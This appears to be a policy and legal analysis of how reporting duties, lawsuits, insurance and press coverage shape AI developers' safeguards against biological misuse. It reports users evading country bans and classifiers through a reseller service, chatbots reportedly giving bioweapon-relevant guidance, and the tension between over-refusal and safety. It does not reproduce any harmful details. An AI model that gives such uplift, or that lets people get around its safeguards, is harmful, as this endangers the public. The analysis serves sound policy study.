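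The argument for protecting victims who report attacks does not apply well to biological attacks. A hacked bank may know how the attackers got in but keep quiet for fear of its regulator, so protecting it can bring out information that other banks need. The victims of a biological attack would be sick people with no such information. The developer would have the useful records, but its chatbot might have contributed to the harm, so protecting the developer would be more like protecting the maker of a faulty product than protecting a victim.

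Protecting reports is easier to justify for biological near misses than for actual attacks, because nobody needs compensation after a near miss and officials have few other ways to learn about it. After an attack, investigators would seek the developer's records anyway, so broad protection would produce less new information. It could also cost the victims much more.

### Five suspected cases of biological misuse

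Anthropic's September 2026 account of five biology cases shows what a report about suspicious users might contain. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. All five cases involved people who got around the company's ban on users in certain countries.

One user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Claude's classifier blocked the requests, but Anthropic investigated further, partly because a military institute was to carry out the work. The company found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The service's operator regained access within days and later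 arranged for more permissive models to answer biology questions that Claude would refuse.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to its weakest ones, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) classes both this work and the mosquito-borne virus project as gain-of-function research, which enhances a pathogen to understand it and its pandemic potential.

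In one case, a reseller's customer had Claude draft an entire grant application on a virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. Anthropic's classifier did not block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, largely with stated medical aims. One of those researchers told Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in official progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

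Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It specifically mentions telling a government only in the mosquito-borne virus case, and it does not name the government. For the disrupted operations in general, it says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

The users' intentions remain unknown. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. They concealed things, but a scientist in a country Anthropic does not serve has a reason to do that even when working on a vaccine. Some may not have known the purpose of their research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic research or defensive.

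The American and European incident rules would not have covered these cases, because no harm is known to have resulted. Moran's bill might not have covered them either, since it concerns uplift to people who would otherwise lack the ability, and these users were trained scientists. A government would reliably learn of such cases only if developers had a separate duty to report suspicious users.

### Privacy and false accusations

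Some developers may start reporting more users even without a duty to do so, if only because of lawsuits like the one over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter without telling the police. In biology, however, developers would struggle to report the right people, because very few people who ask about dangerous microbes are planning an attack.

Suppose that a million people a month ask a chatbot about biology and ten of them are planning attacks. The developer's automatic checks catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 innocent people. If human investigators then cleared 95 percent of the innocent people and none of the attackers, the developer would report about 50 innocent people and nine attackers, so roughly 85 percent of those reported would be innocent. Ten attackers a month is probably a large overestimate,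 and with fewer attackers the innocent share would be even higher.

Anthropic found something similar when it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. Most of the about 35 research projects it identified were ordinary civilian science, even though the company had started with a group it already considered suspicious.

A scientist who is falsely reported could lose a job, a grant or a visa even if the police found nothing. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names partly because naming them could expose them to harm. Moran's bill would protect such people less than it protects developers. A report would have to include any "known or suspected threat actor", and the government could pass the report to the police and intelligence agencies. The bill would keep the report from the public, but its limits on using reports in court apply only to cases against the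 developer.

A duty to report suspicious users would probably also lead to too many reports. A developer that missed an attacker could face a fine and a scandal, while one that reported an innocent virologist would lose at most the customer's subscription. Developers would therefore have good reason to report anyone they had the slightest doubt about, and officials would have to look for real threats among thousands of weak reports. Biologists who expected to be reported might avoid asking legitimate questions or switch to an open-weight model that no company monitors.

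Even accurate reporting requires a developer to keep and examine private conversations. Anthropic argues that it cannot safely offer advanced biological help unless it retains some data and has evidence that users are legitimate. But a vaccine company may not want an outsider to store its unpublished research, and a scientist may not want a record of questions that could later look suspicious.

A narrower duty could reduce these drawbacks. Developers could name a user immediately when someone's life seemed to be in danger, and otherwise describe the suspicious activity without names unless a court ordered them to identify the person. Human reviewers trained in biology could check each case first. Officials would learn less, though. Anthropic could not establish from the conversations whether a scientist works for a weapons programme. A government's secret intelligence might reveal this, but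 only if the government knew who the scientist was.

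## Lawsuits, product liability and insurance

A developer that has obeyed every reporting rule can still be sued by people injured in an attack planned with its chatbot's help. No court has yet decided such a case involving a biological attack. The closest cases concern suicides and shootings, and judges have so far ruled only on preliminary questions. Developers' lawyers must guess from these cases how a court would treat a biological attack.

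### A victim's claim for negligence

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan an attack with a toxin, and a shop worker who has never used the chatbot falls seriously ill. The attacker has no money, so the worker sues the developer. American negligence law varies by state, but she would generally have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her illness, and that the law compensates the kind of damage she suffered.

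Companies usually owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical injury, but not a duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. The worker's lawyers would therefore stress the help the chatbot gave, while the developer's lawyers would describe the company as a bystander. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim proceed because the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing their chatbot app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticises this ruling and expects the companies' lawyers to have better arguments once a court has heard evidence.

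The developer breached its duty if it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 formula, a precaution is reasonable when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. This is the same comparison used earlier to decide whether society gains from safeguards. The worker could also point out that competitors run classifiers that would have blocked the attacker's questions. Industry practice is useful but not conclusive evidence, because a whole industry can be careless.

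Causation is probably harder to prove. The worker must show that, if the developer had been careful, she would more likely than not have escaped injury. Suppose experts agree that the attacker had a 2 percent chance of success with the internet alone and a 3 percent chance with the chatbot. Two of every three successful attacks would then have succeeded anyway, so she would lose. If the chatbot had raised his chance to 5 percent, three of every five successful attacks would have depended on it, and she could win full damages. A court that relied only on such figures would find causation only if the chatbot had more than doubled the attacker's chances.

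The chat records might give the court better evidence. They could show that the attacker was stuck for weeks until the chatbot explained his mistake. The developer could reply that the attacker would have got the same explanation from a textbook or an open-weight model.

The developer would also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued companies that had made the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, partly because it considered the bombers' crime the real cause of the deaths. This precedent is a serious obstacle for the worker, but the fertiliser makers never dealt with the bombers, while a chatbot responds to each user's questions, which the developer can examine. Courts are also less willing to excuse a defendant when the crime is exactly what its precautions should have prevented.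 A developer whose safety framework lists biological attacks as a risk could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable, although it could say that it had no reason to suspect this particular user.

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. In some states, if a jury assigned 90 percent of the fault to the attacker, the developer would owe only a tenth of the damages.

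Ordinary damages include the worker's medical bills and lost wages but exclude many other losses from a biological attack. American courts generally refuse to compensate people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, so a restaurant that closed during an outbreak would probably recover nothing from the developer. Courts also often refuse to reimburse governments for emergency services. Much of a pandemic's cost could therefore remain uncompensated even if victims won every case they were entitled to bring.

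### Whether a chatbot is a product

The worker could also sue under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products. A victim does not have to prove carelessness if the defect is a manufacturing mistake, such as a cracked bottle. If the design itself is dangerous, many states require her to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, which makes the claim resemble negligence.

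Her lawyers would have to show that the chatbot is a product. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that the judge in *Garcia* treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. Goldman considers the distinction unworkable because nobody can discuss the flaws in the app's design without discussing what the app communicates.

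This distinction would be hard to apply in a biological case, because the attacker's advantage came from information. The worker would have a stronger claim if she focused on the developer's safeguards rather than the chatbot's answer. She could argue that the developer ran no biology classifier, failed to review an account that had set off repeated warnings, or let a banned user open a new account the same day. For each defect, she could point to a safer design that the developer could have adopted. She would still have to convince the jury that the safer design would have stopped this attacker, and the developer could argue that a stricter classifier would have blocked thousands of legitimate researchers.

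The judge in *Garcia* allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because Google had allegedly helped build the model and integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model liable for whatever others build with it. Such liability would give developers a reason to check their business customers' safeguards against biological misuse. It could also lead them to stop supplying small companies whose products benefit the public.

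The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems under federal law. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge interprets the bill as requiring developers to prove that they used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. This would help plaintiffs, who usually know much less than developers about how to build a classifier. Companies that deploy a model would be liable mainly if they changed it without authorisation or deliberately misused it. Public Knowledge objects that this would burden open-source developers, who cannot control how others adapt their models and often cannot afford damages. The objection has some force, but if these developers cannot afford damages, people injured with the help of their models might never receive any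 money.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

Several of its provisions would help the shop worker if she lived in Europe. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence once she has presented a plausible case. It must presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that she has shown to be likely. A third party's contribution, such as the attacker's crime,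 does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage.

Even so, she might lose, because the directive's introduction says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied this idea when it held that bad advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's answer to that article. The worker would reply that she was suing over a defective filter, so European judges may have to separate defects in the software from the content of its answers, much as the judge in *Garcia* did.

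### When an answer counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, including court awards of damages. Two older cases about books show how far the protection extends.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts as technical tools, like a compass.

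A chatbot has features of both a book and a technical tool. Its explanation of how vaccines work is like an encyclopedia page, but its diagnosis of a user's failed experiment, based on details he supplied, is closer to a technical tool. Unlike the mushroom book, which injured readers because it was wrong, a chatbot would help an attacker by answering correctly. The worker would have to argue that a correct answer was a defect, which is an unusual claim in product liability law.

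*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) involved accurate instructions. A hired killer had followed a manual for contract killers when he murdered three people. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The publisher conceded, for the purpose of arguing its constitutional defence, that it had intended to help criminals. The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and the publisher later settled.

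*Rice* helps the worker only a little, because the result depended heavily on intent. A developer that forbids weapons-related use and trains its chatbot to refuse does not intend to help attackers, even if its safeguards are poor. The worker's case would be stronger if employees had concluded that the user was planning an attack and the company had kept answering his questions anyway.

The *Garcia* ruling left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Character.AI argued that courts had consistently used the amendment to dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The judge, Anne Conway, said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. Goldman thinks she was plainly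 wrong about the output, because speech is words strung together. He is probably right that higher courts will treat most chatbot answers as speech. They could still hold that detailed help with a weapon is unprotected, particularly if the chatbot tailored it to one person's plan.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, might provide a separate defence. It protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided, which is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the protection seems a poor fit. Developers could respond that the answers come from other people's writing and from the user's request. Public Knowledge believes Section 230 does not cover generative AI but acknowledges that courts have not settled this.

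### Why criminal law rarely reaches a developer

A federal law from 1999 makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one. The law applies only if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular person receiving it plans to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Another federal law forbids knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to develop biological weapons.

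These requirements protect professors, textbook publishers and journalists, who know that a few people in their audience may be dangerous but do not want to help them. They protect developers for the same reason. A company that answers millions of biology questions may be almost certain that some users mean harm, but it does not know which ones. Prosecutors would need more, such as proof that executives knew about a specific plot and let the chatbot keep helping.

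Some officials want to apply criminal law more broadly. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and Rinkerman, in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, describes the state as unusually aggressive. He says one of the central unresolved issues is whether developers have a duty to identify users who are likely to misuse their products. A lower standard of criminal intent, such as recklessness, would deter careless companies more. But it would also expose employees to prison for misjudging an ambiguous question about a virus, so developers would probably make their chatbots refuse far more of these questions.

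### The suits that set expectations

The *Garcia* case ended before an appeals court could review it. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. By then, Public Knowledge reports, Character.AI had introduced a separate, more restrictive model for users under 18 after being sued, and had later stopped them from having open-ended conversations. Legislators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause, but companies evidently do restrict chatbots before a final judgment.

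The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are more relevant to biology because they concern a developer's duty to act on what it knows about a user. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in and around the Canadian town, six of them at its secondary school. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the killer's account about eight months earlier. According to complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the company's safety team recommended telling the police, but its leaders overruled the team and closed the account. The killer then opened another account. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, and Sam Altman has apologised for not contacting them.

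British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September, accusing it of negligence, aiding and abetting, and selling a defective product. The province wants the company to pay for a new school, among other costs, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

By November OpenAI was asking a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits. It argued that conversations with chatbots are protected speech and that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a product. It also pointed out that the killer never mentioned the school in more than 10,000 messages (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). One plaintiff had invoked a rule that requires psychotherapists to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI replied that it should not have to meet that standard (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist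 In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

If OpenAI loses in court, other companies will have a strong reason to tell the police about users whose biology questions seem suspicious, including many innocent scientists. If it wins, a developer could ban a suspected attacker and do nothing more without fearing a lawsuit.

The plaintiffs' best evidence is that OpenAI's own reviewers recognised the danger. A company with no reviewers would have left no such record, which gives developers a reason not to have them. Negligence law can correct this incentive only if courts also hold developers liable for dangers they should have discovered, and it is unclear whether courts will do so.

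OpenAI faces similar claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a perpetrator who had allegedly used ChatGPT. The company argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A developer sued over a biological attack would almost certainly make the same argument. In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the Florida State suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

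State governments are trying another approach. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). In a biological case, this approach would avoid some of the shop worker's problems. A state that sues over a false safety claim often doesn't need to prove that the claim caused a particular injury, so it could act before any attack. But a developer could protect itself by making fewer claims about its safeguards.

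### Liability instead of new rules

In October 2026 the Trump administration presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In September, Bessent had told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" and urged it not to exempt AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

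This was a change of emphasis from the administration's legislative framework of March 2026. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) reports that the framework warned Congress against "open-ended liability", though in a passage about illegal content. The October position has the advantage of requiring no new agency, and it lets courts deal with dangers that no official anticipated. Companies also take the threat of liability seriously enough to lobby about it. FedScoop notes, for example, that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm involving AI.

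However, the policy depends on law that barely exists. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies are responsible for keeping their models from contributing to harm. The administration has not proposed to settle the question by defining a developer's duty or declaring chatbots products. Liability is also weakest for biological attacks, because the damage could be too large for a company to pay and too hard to trace.

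### How rules and lawsuits affect each other

If a developer writes a safety framework to satisfy a regulator, a victim can later use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose the framework promised to review flagged biology conversations within a day, and nobody looked at the attacker's for a month. The promise does not legally define reasonable care, but it makes it harder for the developer to argue that a prompt review was impractical. British Columbia already uses this tactic in its complaint against OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026), the complaint cites the company's threshold for reporting threats and its published guidelines for its models, which advised ChatGPT to "assume best intentions".

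In many states, breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that type of injury. New York's and Illinois's AI acts rule out private lawsuits, so developers there would argue that a violation cannot count as negligence in itself. Courts might still allow it as one piece of evidence. Either way, lawsuits give developers another reason to promise less in their safety frameworks, since a victim's lawyer could quote little from a vague one.

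Complying with the rules helps defendants but usually does not guarantee that they will win. An early version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers further by letting private organisations certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise.

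The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dropped this presumption. It directs a state agency to approve expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Both provisions are in the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

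The clause's effect on a biological case is hard to predict. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes its exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A victim's lawyers would then look at what the auditor found. A favorable finding on the biology classifier would help the developer, but a weakness that the auditor identified and the company never fixed would be strong evidence against it. Developers therefore have more reason to fix what an audit finds than they would have had under the original presumption, when certification alone could have protected them. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to hire an auditor.

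Internal tests create a similar problem. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a report that a model gave beginners dangerous help could persuade a jury that the company knew the risk. Lawyers may advise staff to test less or to write less down. But a company that released a powerful model without testing it would look careless, so the safest course is often to test it and act on the results. Federal evidence rules also encourage repairs. If a developer improves its classifier after an attack, the victims generally cannot use the improvement to prove that the old classifier was inadequate.

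Public disclosures have less protection. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, he cited the company's own reports about security incidents and Altman's calls for the industry to slow down, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). Other developers may conclude that candour increases their legal risk, a problem that the evidence shield in the AI Incident Reporting Act is meant to reduce.

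### What insurers will cover

Liability insurance can make the threat of damages more effective. It guarantees some money for victims, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to inspect the company. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that insurers can encourage safer practices through their prices and policy conditions. For example, an insurer could offer a developer a discount for running a biology classifier and letting outside experts test it.

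Many insurers would rather not cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Many business policies also exclude communicable disease, war or biological attacks. Insurers can predict claims from car accidents because millions of drivers have them independently, but they have no comparable record for biological attacks planned with chatbots. A pandemic would also produce claims on life, health and business policies at the same time.

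If a developer's insurance excludes a harm, a rich company has to pay the damages itself, which could make it more careful than an insured one. A small company may go bankrupt, leaving the victims with nothing.

Even if insurers were willing to cover pandemics, their premiums would give developers little financial reason to prevent one. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 without safeguards, and the developer has a one in five chance of being held liable. An insurer covering up to $1 billion would expect to lose $20,000 a year on that risk. Safeguards that halved the risk would cost $100 million but justify a discount of only $10,000. Insurers may do more to improve safeguards by refusing to cover companies that lack them, especially if the law requires insurance.

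### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should be able to add punitive damages for the larger risk. This would get around the limits on what a company can pay, because the company would pay for that risk while it still had the money and its victims could still sue. Weil also favours strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, and compulsory insurance.

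In the pandemic example, a chatbot without safeguards creates an expected harm of $1 billion a year, of which the developer expects to pay only $10 million. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year of a small attack that injures a few people but could have started a pandemic. To charge the developer for the other $990 million, a court would have to award $49.5 billion in punitive damages after such an attack. If safeguards cut the chance of a small attack to 1 percent, they would save the developer $495 million a year in expected punitive damages. With the $5 million saved in ordinary lawsuits, the developer's total savings would equal the $500 million benefit to society.

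The result depends on small attacks being common enough to serve as warnings. If they happened less than about once in 500 years, the necessary award would exceed the developer's $500 billion in assets, and the original problem would return. The same safeguards must also prevent small attacks and pandemics. If a developer could stop only the small attacks for less money, it would do so and escape the punitive damages, even if a pandemic remained just as likely. And when a classifier fails but nobody is hurt, there is no victim to bring a case.

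Courts would also struggle to calculate the award. Judges and juries would have to estimate how close a small attack came to causing a pandemic, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. An estimate that was far too high could drive useful chatbots off the market. Weil responds to this kind of uncertainty by arguing that regulators have to make similar judgements with less information than the companies they regulate. That is a fair point, but regulators can revise a standard when the evidence changes, while a $49.5 billion judgment would be much harder to correct.

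American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages traditionally require malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits them. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. If the victims of a small attack lost $10 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $90 million, and the safeguards would save the developer less than $1 million a year in punitive damages. However, the Court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, and in 1993 it upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss. Weil's proposal would probably need both legislation and a generous reading of the 1993 decision.

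### Which attacks lawsuits can deter

The earlier example assumed a court would hold the developer liable for a pandemic one time in five. The case law suggests this is not especially pessimistic. Victims would have to trace the attack to a chatbot, overcome the speech defence, establish a duty of care or a product defect, and prove causation despite the attacker's crime. If they had a two in three chance at each step, they would win about 20 percent of the time.

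The people who decide on safeguards have even less to fear from lawsuits than the company does. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000, an executive who stays for ten years has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing one. The trial would come years later, while a faster product launch brings rewards within months.

Liability is more useful against small attacks because the company could afford the damages, especially if the attacker's conversations are still on its servers and show what the chatbot contributed. Even a weak case could force the company to hand over embarrassing documents, so it would have reason to settle. Some precautions against small attacks, including account monitoring and prompt human review, would also hinder someone trying to start a pandemic. Lawsuits over shootings may already be encouraging companies to invest in these precautions. OpenAI agreed to new policies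 for working with Canadian police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, long before any court had decided whether it owed the victims anything.

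## Press coverage and reputation

A news story can cost a developer money within days, even if nobody has suffered harm or broken a law. Two newspaper investigations in 2026 put this kind of pressure on developers over biological risk. In April, The New York Times published scientists' accounts of chatbots giving them answers relevant to biological weapons. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported how OpenAI had dealt with users who asked for help with such weapons.

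### The New York Times investigation

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reprints the Times article, which draws on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had with chatbots. AI companies had hired some of the scientists to test their products. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that a chatbot he tested before its release had planned an attack for him, including details he had not thought to ask for. He would not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A Google research tool gave another scientist, who spoke anonymously, a very long answer about a virus that once caused a pandemic. He thought the answer contained mistakes but could still have helped someone dangerous.

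OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for anyone to cause harm. Google said its newest models would refuse the more serious questions. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. She also said that Anthropic deliberately accepted that its models would refuse some harmless biology questions.

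Outside experts disagreed. One found some of the chatbots' ideas realistic, and another thought they could help skilled biologists refine a plan. A virologist doubted that an amateur could build a virus with a chatbot's help, but he worried about experienced people using one. The Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

### The Wall Street Journal investigation

The Journal published its investigation on 25 July, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guidance. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and federal law did not require it to.

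Much of the Journal's reporting relies on unnamed sources. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes them as current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. Employees said that a high school biology student could have followed some of the guidance. The claim that experts judged some answers "deadly accurate" comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

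The most troubling case in Antena 3's *WSJ* also comes from unnamed people. A user obtained detailed guidance about a toxin and then said he intended to kill his parents. OpenAI suspended his account without contacting the police. The company says it contacts the authorities when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, so it may have doubted that he was serious. If the report is accurate, that was a risky judgement to make without an investigation by someone who could identify him.

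OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. This matters because poisons are not contagious. The company also said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and tests them before release, and that its safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. The Journal reported that people had asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions. It was unclear whether they wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits.

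### GPT-5's risk rating

In June 2025, OpenAI executives predicted that coming models would reach the high-risk level in the company's safety framework (Fortune, 2025), which gave journalists a standard by which to judge the company. OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer. According to the Journal's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI flagged the model internally as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse requests too often, because this would block health researchers.

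A lower rating can save a company money, since the rating helps determine which safeguards a model needs. But a company that rates a model as dangerous out of caution should be free to lower the rating if it gets better evidence. Otherwise, it would have a reason to avoid giving high ratings. The employees' continuing discoveries suggest that OpenAI's evidence was not reassuring, but outsiders cannot be sure without the test results. The public record is also confusing, because The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* lists both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 as models that OpenAI rated "High". If OpenAI did lower GPT-5's rating, it evidently did not apply the lower rating to every later model.

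The reported warning about refusals is easier to explain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, discusses a move from "hard refusals" to "safe-completions", which give as much help as the company considers safe. A manager who wanted fewer refusals was therefore following a published policy. It would be more serious if managers used this policy to dismiss employees' concerns about particular dangerous answers, but the available accounts don't establish whether they did.

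### How a story becomes a cost

Customers can leave after a scandal, but few people choose a chatbot for its biological safeguards. The customers who care most about biology answers are biologists, and many of them want fewer refusals. Hospitals, universities and government agencies may react more strongly because they have reputations of their own to protect. In the earlier example, a scandal cost the developer $150 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose that much if its sales fell by just 0.75 percent for a year. There appears to be no public estimate of what either investigation actually cost.

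Employees may also leave or tell journalists what they know, so a company that ignores their objections is more likely to see those objections reported in the press. The company can take the objections seriously or let fewer employees see the records. Restricting the records is easier, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

Investors have a financial reason to care about a story that makes lawsuits or new regulation more likely. Legislators can use a story to justify a bill or summon executives to a hearing. Both groups also respond to safety problems outside biology. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* and The Decoder both ended their short accounts of the Journal's findings with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which had become public the same month. Readers would form one general impression of OpenAI's safety. A company with several safety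 problems may therefore gain little from fixing its biology filters, because the other problems will keep its reputation poor.

A news story can also help victims in a later lawsuit. American courts usually won't accept a newspaper article as proof that the events in it happened, but victims' lawyers can use it to work out which documents to request and to help prove that the company knew about a danger. If the shop worker in the earlier example fell ill in 2027, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had never considered that users might ask for help with toxins.

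### What changed after each story

The product changes that the Times described all happened before it published, so readers' anger cannot have caused them, though private warnings from experts may have contributed. Relman said that the company he worked for added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. According to Esvelt, Anthropic changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss one threat to agriculture. Google's newer models were already refusing some of the questions.

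In June, after the Times's reporting, the heads of several AI companies signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Fortune (2026) mentioned that reporting in its article about the letter. OpenAI published a plan for biological defence, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the same month. The Times may have influenced the timing of either, but OpenAI had announced more biological safety testing a year earlier, and the letter proposed duties for DNA suppliers, not for chatbots.

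At least one report overstated the effect of The Wall Street Journal's story on Congress. The Turkish report *Wall Street Journal duyurdu*, from Yeniçağ, claimed that the revelations had opened the way for tough laws and led Congress to speed up bills, including the AI Incident Reporting Act. But that bill, Nathaniel Moran's, dated from June, a month before the story, and the House still had not voted on it by late August. Yeniçağ also credited the story with a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, while a Business Today headline linked that idea to the Hugging Face breach. The Senate investigation of OpenAI that began in September also concerned the breach, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026).

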